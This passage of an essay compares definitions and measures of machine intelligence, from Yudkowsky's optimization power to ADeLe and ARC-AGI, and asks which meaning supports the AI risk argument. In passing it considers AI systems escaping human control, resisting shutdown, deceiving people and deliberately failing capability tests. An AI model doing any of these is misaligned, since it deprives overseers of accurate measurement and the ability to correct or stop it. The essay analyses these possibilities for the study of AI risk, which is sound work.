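Nobody can count the outcomes "at least as good" without knowing what the agent considers good, and given the right preferences, anything looks powerful. If a rock wanted above all to stay exactly where it is, it would have achieved one of the rarest outcomes available to it. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson, who shared a blog with Yudkowsky at the time, made this point but added that it didn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

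Yudkowsky proposes to infer an agent's preferences from some of the evidence, use them to infer its power, and then test both by predicting what happens next. Saying that Deep Blue wants to win is useful because it predicts the end of the game better than any guess about its individual moves, whereas saying that a rock wants to stay put predicts nothing that physics doesn't already predict. The description must also be short enough to be useful, which rules out explaining a lottery draw by saying that the lottery wanted those numbers.

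This measure works well for systems with stable and fairly simple goals. It works less well for people, who are a necessary point of comparison for the growth premise. Some human preferences may be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and Yudkowsky accepts that a process cycling through such preferences can't be interpreted as optimizing. Machines more capable than their observers are also hard to measure. When chance is involved, the observer has to judge an agent's plan by its expected results, and a smarter agent may know the odds better. Yudkowsky notes that the observer will then underestimate the agent's power. The sign of this would be an agent that keeps getting better results than the observer expects from its plans.

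### Resources and domains

Hanson first asked how the definition distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people bring about unlikely outcomes. Someone who stumbles on the password to an enormous bank account can achieve far more without becoming any smarter. Yudkowsky replied that he never meant raw bits in a single domain to count as intelligence, and that efficiency and breadth would distinguish it from wealth and power. If money counts as a resource, dividing by resources removes much of the advantage of being rich.

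However, the division itself gives badly wrong results. An agent that picks an option at random from a huge set with no ties will average about 1.4 bits, since it is sometimes lucky and can never score below zero. An agent that examines 1,000 random options and keeps the best will average about 10.8 bits. The first agent therefore gets 1.4 bits per option examined and the second about 0.011, so choosing at random counts as more than 130 times as intelligent as searching.

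In a similar example from Yudkowsky, one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve the same number of bits per operation, but the second is probably much better designed, because blind guessing would take about a trillion times as many tries to achieve 80 bits as 40.

Hanson thought dividing by resources "really won't do" and suggested a production function, which economists use to describe how output on a task depends on each input. One could then ask how much output rises with a little more computing power or a slightly higher IQ while everything else stays fixed. He admitted it would be hard to group so many tasks and inputs sensibly, and to say which inputs count as intelligence.

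Yudkowsky replied that economists can usually rely on market prices for valuation, which only passes the problem to the traders. Prices can't measure how smart a whole economy is, and a powerful AI might abandon money or find a route that skips the intermediate steps in the economist's diagram. Resources are also hard to compare from outside. If a mind gives up two units of processor time for one unit of memory, the memory may be worth twice as much, or the mind may use processors badly. Hanson answered that a production function would still be closer to reality, even with output measured in bits.

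Yudkowsky then conceded a good deal. He called the division more a reminder to pay attention to resources than a formula, and said he might have to be content with a partial ranking, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Such a ranking can't show that machines will *far* surpass people, or compare a machine with a person when the two use different kinds of resources.

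It is also unclear whose resources to count. A reader pointed out that the same person could build a far better vehicle today than in 1900, and a far worse one on a desert island. Yudkowsky agreed that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, and said this is one reason to speak of optimization *processes* instead of individual optimizers. But on that view, a person's score includes the work of many other people, as does the score of an AI trained on their writing.

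The definition has no list of domains and no rule for combining results across them. Adding the bits would make the task with ten million identical digits outweigh everything else a system can do. Counting the domains in which a system does well depends on where one domain ends and the next begins, since chess could be one domain or three. Weighting the domains by importance would help, but the weights would need as much justification as those in universal intelligence.

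### Power without efficiency

Even with agreed units and domains, the word "efficient" is a problem for the argument, because the danger premise depends on what a machine can do, however wastefully. An AI that wiped out humanity using ten times as much electricity as necessary would do the same harm as an efficient one. Yudkowsky says that the notion of a "powerful optimization process" is necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm humanity on a global scale, and that notion does not require efficiency.

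The growth premise has a similar problem. A reader of the draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper objected to their listing more computing power among the advantages of machines. The reader wrote that more computing power surely raises a machine's optimization power, but not its intelligence as they had defined it. It can even lower that intelligence. If a machine's computing power doubles and its bits of optimization power rise by only a tenth, it has become less efficient. This may be common, since Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only linear gains in its rating. The argument therefore equivocates again, because the definition concerns efficiency, while much of the case for growth and nearly all of the case for danger concern power.

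A defender can fix this by dropping efficiency and using raw cross-domain power in every premise. Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is Intelligence?*, still divides by resources, though he admits that the definition is imprecise. He describes "optimization power" as the ability to achieve goals across a range of environments, which is Legg and Hutter's informal definition and does not use bits.

If efficiency is dropped from the definition, Hanson's first question applies again, because wealth and organisation would then count as intelligence. In an interview with Richard Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson calls any ordinary corporation "a superintelligence of sorts". It can do far more than any one person and it improves itself, but it does so slowly and has not taken over the world. The best answer is that the threshold for danger is the combined power of everyone who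 might resist, not the power of one person. Muehlhauser and Salamon compared machines with humanity as a whole. This comparison makes the danger premise more plausible, but the growth premise must then be that machines will outdo billions of people working together with all their tools, including other machines.

### Whether "intelligence" is just betterness

In 2011 Hanson argued that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much like a comprehensive theory of "betterness". Cars, cities and cups of tea can all get better, but nobody expects one discovery to improve everything. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) argues that "intelligence" covers basically all mental tasks, that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that improvements that help with everything are rare. He concludes that one AI project is unlikely to find an insight that takes it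 from tiny to ruling the world within weeks.

A critic replied that the comparison is unfair, because better tea and better cars share no mechanism while many mental abilities might. Yudkowsky, debating Hanson that year, gave reasons to think that mental abilities do share one. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, humans have completely outcompeted chimpanzees, and the invention of science allowed progress in many different fields. Hanson suggested that test scores could go together for other reasons, for example because people tend to marry partners like themselves, and that humans may owe their lead over chimpanzees to accumulated culture rather than better brain architecture.

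The objection is to assuming that an ability measured across every domain will grow in all of them together. Yudkowsky needs gains in one domain, AI design, to bring gains in the others, and a definition that merely includes all domains can't show that they will. The objection doesn't show that the definition is ambiguous, and Hanson expects machines eventually to be better than us at nearly all mental tasks.

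### The evidence for growth

Yudkowsky was more cautious about the definition than many who quote it. In the 2013 paper, he says that he invented it for other purposes, that it may not suit the intelligence explosion, and that most of what history records does not correspond directly to how narrow a target is. His evidence about growth comes from chess ratings, brain sizes, transistor counts, economic output and the pace of human evolution. Someone would have to translate this evidence into bits to use it in an argument that keeps to one meaning of "intelligence".

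The translation matters because bits are logarithmic. For a blind search, each extra bit doubles the work. Yudkowsky describes a pessimistic view on which this is true of most interesting problems, so that an AI investing work $w$ in itself gains only $\log_2 w$. With $w = 1{,}024$, the first gain is 10. Reinvesting that 10 raises the total only to about 10.01, so the intelligence explosion stops. Yudkowsky doubts this view, partly because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. However, that is evidence about what brains achieve in the world, and nobody knows how many bits separate the three.

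The logarithm is also optional in Yudkowsky's definition, and the score can be left as an improbability. A steady gain of one bit a year on the logarithmic scale would then be a yearly doubling, so whether growth looks explosive again depends on the choice of scale.

Yudkowsky says that optimization power can't be measured exactly outside small, formal domains, and compares it to an ideal that other measures approximate. Neither he nor Muehlhauser and Salamon give a score in bits for people or for any general AI system. The closest practical example may be a 2022 study of language models by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. In one part of the study, a model wrote many answers to the same question, and a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, picked the best. The researchers calculated how far this selection moved the output from what the first model would normally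 write, which is close to counting bits.

A count of this kind measures the amount of selection, not the model's ability. Picking the best of 1,000 answers averages about 10.8 bits for a weak model and a strong one alike, because the baseline is the model's own ordinary output. Comparing the two models, or either one with a person, would require a shared baseline.

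## Universal psychometrics: ability measured against task difficulty

Neither universal intelligence nor optimization power provides a score for a person. The computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to fill this gap with a single test that people, animals and machines could all take. An ordinary IQ test can't do this because it ranks a person against other people, and as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out, nobody can say which machines a machine should be compared with. They wanted to derive each task's difficulty from the theory of computation, so that a score wouldn't depend on how anyone else had done.

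### Sequences of letters

The C-test, from the late 1990s, was an early result of this approach. Test-takers continue sequences of letters. For example, "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" is followed by g, because it alternates between two sequences, one running backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and the other taking every second letter (a, c, e, g). This item has a difficulty of 12, while the easier "a, d, g, j" has a difficulty of 9. Difficulty is measured by $Kt$, Levin's computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. The test excludes any sequence that has a second explanation about as simple as the first, because the right answer to such a sequence could depend on the choice of reference machine.

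People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on a standard IQ test. But in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple program specialised for IQ tests could do reasonably well on them. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test measures at most a part of intelligence. It doesn't test planning, for instance.

### The anytime test

In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed a test that uses interactive environments like those in Υ. They called it an "anytime" test because the tester can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs.

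Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average zero. The agent must also always be able to affect its later rewards, so it can't get stuck where nothing it does matters. An environment's complexity is the length of its program plus the logarithm of the longest time the program takes to respond on any turn. The test then works as follows:

1. It starts with an environment of complexity 1 and a time slot of one microsecond.
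2. The agent plays until the slot ends, and the test records its average reward, $R$.
3. The test multiplies the complexity by $1 + R/2$ and the time slot by 1.5, and picks an environment the agent hasn't seen.
4. This repeats until the tester stops. The agent's score is the average of all the values of $R$.

An agent that averages 0.5 at complexity 8 therefore moves up to 10, and one that averages −0.5 drops to 6. Making the step proportional to the reward prevents a form of cheating. If any loss, however small, sent an agent back to easier environments, it could win easily there, lose narrowly in harder ones, and repeat this forever. It would average about 0.5 without solving anything difficult.

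The test averages rewards because a very fast agent that was barely better than random could otherwise accumulate a large total. But averaging lets an agent stop after a lucky start and keep its high score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore discard an agent's most recent rewards when it goes idle. If it makes ten moves in the first half of the allotted time and then stops, only the first five count.

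The anytime test handles speed less successfully. The first 35 slots are shorter than a second, so a person who needs a second to move would score zero in all of them. Those slots take about three seconds in total, but each counts as much as any later one. Because the slots grow so quickly, a 20-minute test has room for only about 50 environments, and this person would score zero in 70% of them. A tester who knows how fast the test-taker is can start with longer slots, but then a person and a machine would no longer be taking the same test. Υ ignores speed, which is a fault in a measure meant to bear on control. The anytime test includes speed but mixes it with ability, so a low score could mean the test-taker is slow or not very capable.

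### People against a simple learning program

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version that did not adapt to the test-taker or measure speed. Twenty people aged 20 to 50 from a university department each took a test with seven environments, and a standard Q-learning program took the same 20 tests.

Each environment had three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, went round the cells in a repeating pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards respectively. The test-taker had to work out which character was which and where Good would go next. There were 20 moves in the smallest environment, 80 in the largest and 350 across all the environments. Human test-takers saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have given them an unfair hint.

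People averaged 0.237 and the program averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.506$). A sample of 20 can't show that the two averages are equal, but the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval running from a lead of about 0.09 for the program to a lead of about 0.05 for people. A large human advantage on this test is therefore very unlikely.

The idea of computing difficulty got some support. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated each environment's complexity by compressing the pattern that Good and Evil followed. Rewards tended to fall as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for the program.

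The researchers considered several explanations for the tie. The program had an advantage because they had tuned its two settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of the same kind. The trials may also have been too few and too short, but Q-learning improves slowly, so longer trials might have helped it more than they helped people, who already found some of the hardest patterns very difficult. The researchers mainly attributed the tie to the choice of environments. Favouring simple programs gives test-takers little opportunity to build on earlier knowledge or deal with others, and Good and Evil follow their pattern whatever the test-taker does.

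*On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) points out that adding other agents to the test creates a circularity. The difficulty of a game depends on how intelligent the opponents are, so the tester has to measure the opponents before knowing how difficult the test is. This matters for the danger premise, which is about whether a machine could get the better of people, because we can't measure how difficult that is by program length alone.

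### What the tie says about validity

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and it can be valid within one group but not across groups. An English vocabulary test may be a decent guide to which English speakers learn quickly, but useless for comparing them with French speakers. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues similarly conclude that a test that works for humans and for machines separately may fail to put them on one scale.

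The researchers already thought that Q-learning was not very intelligent, so when it matched people, they decided that the test was not general enough. This was reasonable, but it means that they were checking the formal definition against an informal idea of intelligence that nobody had defined.

A defender of the risk argument could refuse to do this and insist that "intelligence" means the score on this test, which would remove the equivocation. But then a program that nobody has trouble controlling would be as intelligent as a person, and a better-tuned version might be more intelligent and just as harmless. This definition would make the growth premise easy to support but leave the danger premise without support.

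### Capability and generality

A single average hides how an agent's success varies with difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe illustrated this in 2010 with hypothetical curves of reward against complexity for four agents. When the average extends over increasingly complex environments, three of the agents tie and the other comes last. When most of the weight is on simple environments, as in Υ, the agent that came last moves up to second.

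Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, responded by splitting general intelligence into two quantities. Let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that a system solves. Its capability is the area under this curve:

$$\text{capability} = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

A system's generality depends on how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get harder. A fully general system solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it. A less general one solves some hard tasks but fails some easy ones, usually because it is good at particular kinds of task. Ability and generality are both "non-populational", meaning they depend only on the system's own results.

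Suppose two systems have the following success rates at ten levels of difficulty, each one unit wide.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady system | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Patchy system | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 |

The two systems have the same capability but would be dangerous in different ways. If a harmful plan takes ten separate steps at level 3, the steady system will always complete it, while the patchy system has a chance of $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, if its failures are independent. If the plan needs one breakthrough at level 8, the steady system can't do it, while the patchy one succeeds 30% of the time and may do better if it can retry. So we can't tell which system is more dangerous from capability alone or generality alone.

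Capability also depends on the scale of difficulty. Doubling the width of each level from 6 to 10 would raise the patchy system's capability to 6.5 and leave the steady system's at 5. The definition of capability therefore needs an interval scale of difficulty. $Kt$ at least has a definite unit, the bit, although nobody has shown that an extra bit adds the same amount of difficulty everywhere on the scale.

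### Eighteen scales for language models

The most ambitious use of these curves so far is in evaluating language models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of test questions called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". The paper's rubrics cover 18 kinds of demand that a question can make. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, five are types of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

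Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above". In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out that Sally will look in the basket may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions, taken from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, on all 18 scales. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 cases by hand. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is generally considered good.

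Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models and drew 18 curves for each model, one per demand. For each curve, they used only questions on which no other demand was higher, so that a model wouldn't score low on reasoning because it lacked knowledge. A model's ability is the area under its fitted curve, which is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

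The abilities did not all improve together. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models that reason step by step before answering did better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. The finding about other minds is based on only about 300 questions.

To test whether the ratings could predict results, the researchers trained a simple statistical model for each language model to estimate, from a question's demands, the chance that the language model would answer it correctly. They measured accuracy by how often the statistical model gave a higher chance to a question the language model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

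| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The comparison method, a language model trained on the text of the questions, took 300 hours of computing for each system, while the method using demand ratings took about four seconds once the ratings existed. The ratings clearly capture something that also applies to unfamiliar questions. But the drop on new benchmarks was largest for the reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, the figure fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. If they are right, the method needs harder questions for the systems most relevant to the risk argument.

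*Nature* published the study in 2026. The ADeLe Team has since called for new versions, because much more powerful models and agents have appeared. The team also used the ratings to check whether 14 benchmarks measured the abilities their designers said they did, and gave nine of them a validity score of zero. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on ADeLe to propose measuring AI systems' propensities, or how they tend to behave, as well as their capabilities.

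### Human success rates as the yardstick

ADeLe gives up the original plan of deriving difficulty from computation theory. Zhou and colleagues considered using generated problems, such as chains of reasoning of increasing length, but decided the resulting scales would be too narrow and not comparable with each other. They used human success rates instead. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, which is everyone at level 1 and one person in 10,000 at level 5. The rubrics only approximate this, since the researchers didn't test the questions on large numbers of people.

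This makes it easier to compare machines with people, which the growth premise requires. If the rule holds, Llama's 4.3 corresponds to questions that about one person in 2,000 could answer. Machines would then already know much more natural science than the average person, and this has not caused anyone to lose control of Llama.

The same rule is less useful far above the human level. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending the scales to 10 and beyond, but only about eight people alive could answer a question at level 10, and at level 11 the expected number is less than one. Human success rates can't separate the levels above that, so comparing the difficulty of superhuman tasks requires another measure, which computation theory was supposed to provide.

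### One quantity or several

These scales suit the orthogonality thesis fairly well. We can't infer what a system wants from its success on a set of tasks, and measuring propensities separately would keep its abilities distinct from its goals. This works only if the system tries, since a capable system that chose to fail would get a low score. The scales suit the danger premise less well. ADeLe v1.0 consists of written questions, few of which require a model to act over time or respond to other agents, so a high score on all 18 scales wouldn't show that a system could resist being switched off.

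A defender of the risk argument who wants one number could still use capability, calculated over an agreed set of tasks. That number would be univocal, and people could estimate it for real systems. But the steady and patchy systems have the same capability and pose different dangers, so "more intelligent" would have to refer to at least two quantities to be very useful for comparing them. ADeLe has 18, although Zhou and colleagues found that six of their measures predicted results almost as well as the full set.

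The second quantity matters less as capability approaches the maximum. Suppose that every task needed to escape human control lies somewhere in the ten levels of the table, and count only the area within them. A system with a capability of 9.9 out of 10 must solve at least 90% of the tasks at every level, because its failures add up to only 0.1, so it makes little difference whether the system is steady or patchy. A defender who expects machines to get this far could therefore use one number, but would have to show that the collection of tasks is the right one. The system could still fail 10% of the tasks at some level. Those tasks could all be of one kind, such as deceiving a suspicious person, and escape might depend on tasks of that kind.

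## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Universal psychometrics defines capability by which tasks a system solves, regardless of how it came to solve them. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought that how a system learns matters most, so in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than how skilled it is. The proposal explains why few people would call a chess program intelligent. But a machine can become more skilled without learning more efficiently, so anyone making the risk argument needs to specify which of the two will grow.

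### Skill that developers can buy

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things. Chollet points out that this inference fails for machines, because developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. A program could store a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and always copy the move from the most similar one. With enough stored situations it would play very well, but it would be useless at a game with different rules. Chollet compares a program that merely encodes its designer's solution to the ink and paper that hold the proof of a theorem.

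So Chollet treats intelligence as a property of the learner and skill as a property of the program it produces. During training, the learner receives examples of a task and feedback, and ends by producing a "skill program", a frozen program for that task. The skill program is then run on new situations without the learner's help, and its skill is its average result. For instance, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is a learner, and the finished network for one game is a skill program.

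### The formula

For a single task, and assuming that training succeeds, the learner's score is

$$\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{GD}{P + E}$$

A system's intelligence is the average of these scores over a chosen scope of tasks. The full version also averages over the courses training might take, with failed training counted as zero.

The value is how much the scorer cares about the task. The other terms use Kolmogorov complexity, which Chollet writes as $H$. $H(x|y)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when given $y$. Let $S$ be the shortest program that is skilled enough at the task, and $L_0$ the learner before training.

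- $P$ stands for priors, the share of the solution that the learner starts with: $P = \dfrac{H(S) - H(S|L_0)}{H(S)}$.
- $E$ stands for experience, the relevant information that the learner receives in training. If $L_t$ is the learner at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it gets there, $E = \dfrac{1}{H(S)}\displaystyle\sum_t \left[H(S|L_t) - H(S|L_t, d_t)\right]$.
- $GD$ stands for generalization difficulty, or how far the task departs from what the learner has seen. If $T$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, $GD = \dfrac{H(S|T, L_0)}{H(S)}$.

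Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 "true". One of the simplest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stores every point and copies the label of the nearest one would have labelled it correctly. Legg and Hutter's measure rewards a preference for simple hypotheses, whereas Chollet thinks that being ready for surprises often takes more than the simplest program that fits past data.

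Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and three systems end up equally skilled at it. The fast learner starts with 200 bits of the solution and gets the other 800 from training. The slow learner also starts with 200, but it has to go through the same training four times before it learns anything from it. Each pass counts as experience because the information is still new to the learner. The preloaded system has the whole solution built in. For the two learners, suppose half of the solution is in neither their initial knowledge nor the simplest program that fits the training examples. With value and skill set to 1, the scores are as follows.

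| System | $P$ | $E$ | $GD$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.5 | about 0.15 |
| Preloaded system | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The preloaded system scores zero even though it does the task as well as the others. A learner would also score zero if its training were so thorough that the simplest program fitting it could also pass the test, because the test would then require no generalization.

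### Uncomputable, and relative to a scope

Chollet's score is uncomputable for the same reason as universal intelligence. It is also harder to bound, because it divides one complexity by another, and upper bounds on both do not bound the ratio. The choice of reference machine matters less than it does for Υ, because a few extra bits hardly change the ratio when both programs are long. They can change it a lot if the solution is short.

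The score depends by design on which tasks are in scope. Chollet rejects a single absolute scale for all intelligence and compares the human mind to the human body, which is versatile by the standards of animals but unfit for most of the universe. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map but much worse at finding the longest. Chollet says that valuing one scope over another is entirely subjective, and recommends human tasks, at least for now. A defender of the risk argument can accept this and choose a scope that includes the tasks that matter in a struggle for control.

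Comparing a machine with a person is harder. Chollet says a fair comparison needs a shared scope, the same skill threshold and similar prior knowledge. Today's language models start a task knowing far more than any person, so comparing them with people doesn't meet the last condition.

The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet doesn't present the definition as the only correct one either.

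### Puzzles as a substitute for the formula

Chollet's practical test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is designed to hold the uncomputable terms fixed. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. The puzzles assume only knowledge people seem to be born with, such as that objects persist and how to compare small numbers. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 private. If all test-takers have the same priors, see the same few examples and face equally unfamiliar tasks, the more skilled ones must be more efficient learners.

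Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that the test doesn't quantify generalization difficulty, that nobody had shown its scores predict success at anything else, and that programs might solve it by shortcuts. Scores rose slowly for years. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved 20% of the private puzzles. By early 2024 developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best score was still around 34%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing.

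ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, followed in March 2025. According to ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that now runs the tests, at least two people had solved each task within two attempts, and the best entry in that year's competition scored 24% at 20 cents a task. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that Yi-Chia Chen won the next year's competition with 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions an AI uses on each level with the number that people need the first time they play (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). A score of 100% means matching or beating the human baseline on every level.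 Chollet suggested a similar format in 2019, in which the score would be the amount of feedback a test-taker needs before it can do the task reliably.

The table gives the highest model scores in ARC Prize's *Results* up to 20 November 2026, and Faisal's figure for the "standard harness" on ARC-AGI-3. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game.

| Test | People | Early machine score | Best score by late 2026 |
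|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | At least one of three high-IQ people solved each puzzle | 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved each puzzle | 24% (2025 competition) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People can solve every game | 0.51% (March 2026) | 81.2% with the standard harness, 100% with a provider's adapter |

The harness greatly affects a model's score. The standard harness lets a model keep notes of its choice from move to move, while the "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, for $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, for $19,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar jump for an earlier model. Zeng and colleagues used a harness that has the model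 write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens. With this harness, unmodified existing models scored about 99% on the public games.

Chollet's formula scores a whole system, so it matters which parts count as the learner and which as priors. A better memory adds little knowledge about any game, so it seems fair to count it as part of the learner. Instructions to experiment like a physicist contain some of the designers' own knowledge of how to solve such games, so they should count as priors.

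### What the tests leave out

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and calls this a key measure of efficiency. But Chollet's formula doesn't include running costs, and he mentions computing, time and energy only as possible additions. The leaderboard doesn't show priors or training experience, which are the terms in his formula.

This omission is large because a leading model has trained on much of what people have written before it makes its first move, and its developers may also have trained it on similar puzzles. Counting the words in its training data can't correct for this, because only information relevant to the solution counts against a system, and working out how much is relevant requires $H$.

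A few researchers do restrict training. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on only the ARC puzzles. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% in ARC-AGI-2. By Chollet's definition, this network might be more intelligent than a model that scores 98.5%, but nobody can work out whether it is. Vakde considers learning from little data the most important problem in AI and thinks the benchmark is still far from solved if systems trained on a lot of data are excluded.

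People's priors go uncounted too. An adult who sits down to ARC-AGI-3 may never have seen these games but has probably played others.

### Whether efficiency will grow

If "intelligence" means Chollet's ratio, the growth premise is that machines will come to learn far more efficiently than people. Growing skill doesn't establish this. If developers double the relevant information a system receives, before and during training, and its skill rises from 0.8 to 0.9, its score falls by almost half, provided nothing else changes. Self-improvement doesn't establish it either. A machine that passes everything it has learned to its successor gives the successor more priors, which lower the successor's score on the tasks they help with, even though the successor is more able.

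The record still gives the premise some support. The long stall before 2024 suggests that scale alone did little for this kind of learning, but AI systems have clearly improved at it since. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, so within a new game it already learns more efficiently than most people. This is good evidence that machines have caught up with us in the part of efficiency measured so far. It can't show that they are "well past" us, because the score is capped at 100%.

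Chollet's 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" had argued that runaway growth in intelligence won't happen. In his own summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, intelligence is situational, and a brain is one part of a system that includes the body, other people and culture. He adds that our environment, not our brain, now limits us, and that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in our civilisation. On this view, a better artificial brain would soon run into limits elsewhere. Mind Matters (2018) reports that Chollet expected intelligence to keep increasing with civilisation and AI, but at a linear pace, as in science.

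The essay also appealed to the No Free Lunch theorem, by which all problem-solving methods do equally well on average over every possible problem. This argument drew the sharpest replies. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theorem is a trivial point about random problems. A similarly titled forum post, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, added that our universe isn't random and that a superintelligence would only have to outperform people in this one. The objection is right, and Chollet's 2019 paper accepts that the tasks that matter in our universe are not spread evenly over all possible tasks.

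Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the environment. Yudkowsky called this a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. He also noted that Go programs had recently improved impressively fast without redesigning themselves, so machines could gain ability quickly even if self-improvement added little.

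The point about the environment is the strongest part of Chollet's case, and resembles Vinding's objection about hands and tools. It counts against the idea that one isolated machine could think its way to great power, but less against the idea that many machines could do so with access to what people have already built. The growth premise also doesn't need an intelligence explosion, because linear progress would still take machines past us, although people would have more time to react.

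In his later paper, Chollet sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is an upper limit, and says that people may build systems that generalize better than we do or over a wider scope. That is consistent with his 2017 essay, which was about the speed of progress rather than whether superhuman machines are possible. According to Faisal, nine years after that essay, ARC Prize's organisers think that leading AI systems can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, and cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They are preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 to test whether machines can come up with genuinely new ideas, an ability that AI research presumably also requires.

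### Whether efficiency is what makes a machine dangerous

Efficiency causes the same problem for the danger premise here as it does in Yudkowsky's definition. If a system had trained on every known way to break into a computer, a break-in would add almost nothing to its score under Chollet's formula, but would do just as much harm. A very efficient learner with no experience is harmless until someone teaches it something.

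Efficiency still matters in a conflict, because people would respond with measures the machine had never encountered. A learner that needs a million attempts can't practise on an event that happens once. But it might practise in a simulation beforehand, and one copy can pass on what it learns to all the others. Slow learning is therefore a weaker safeguard in a machine than in a person.

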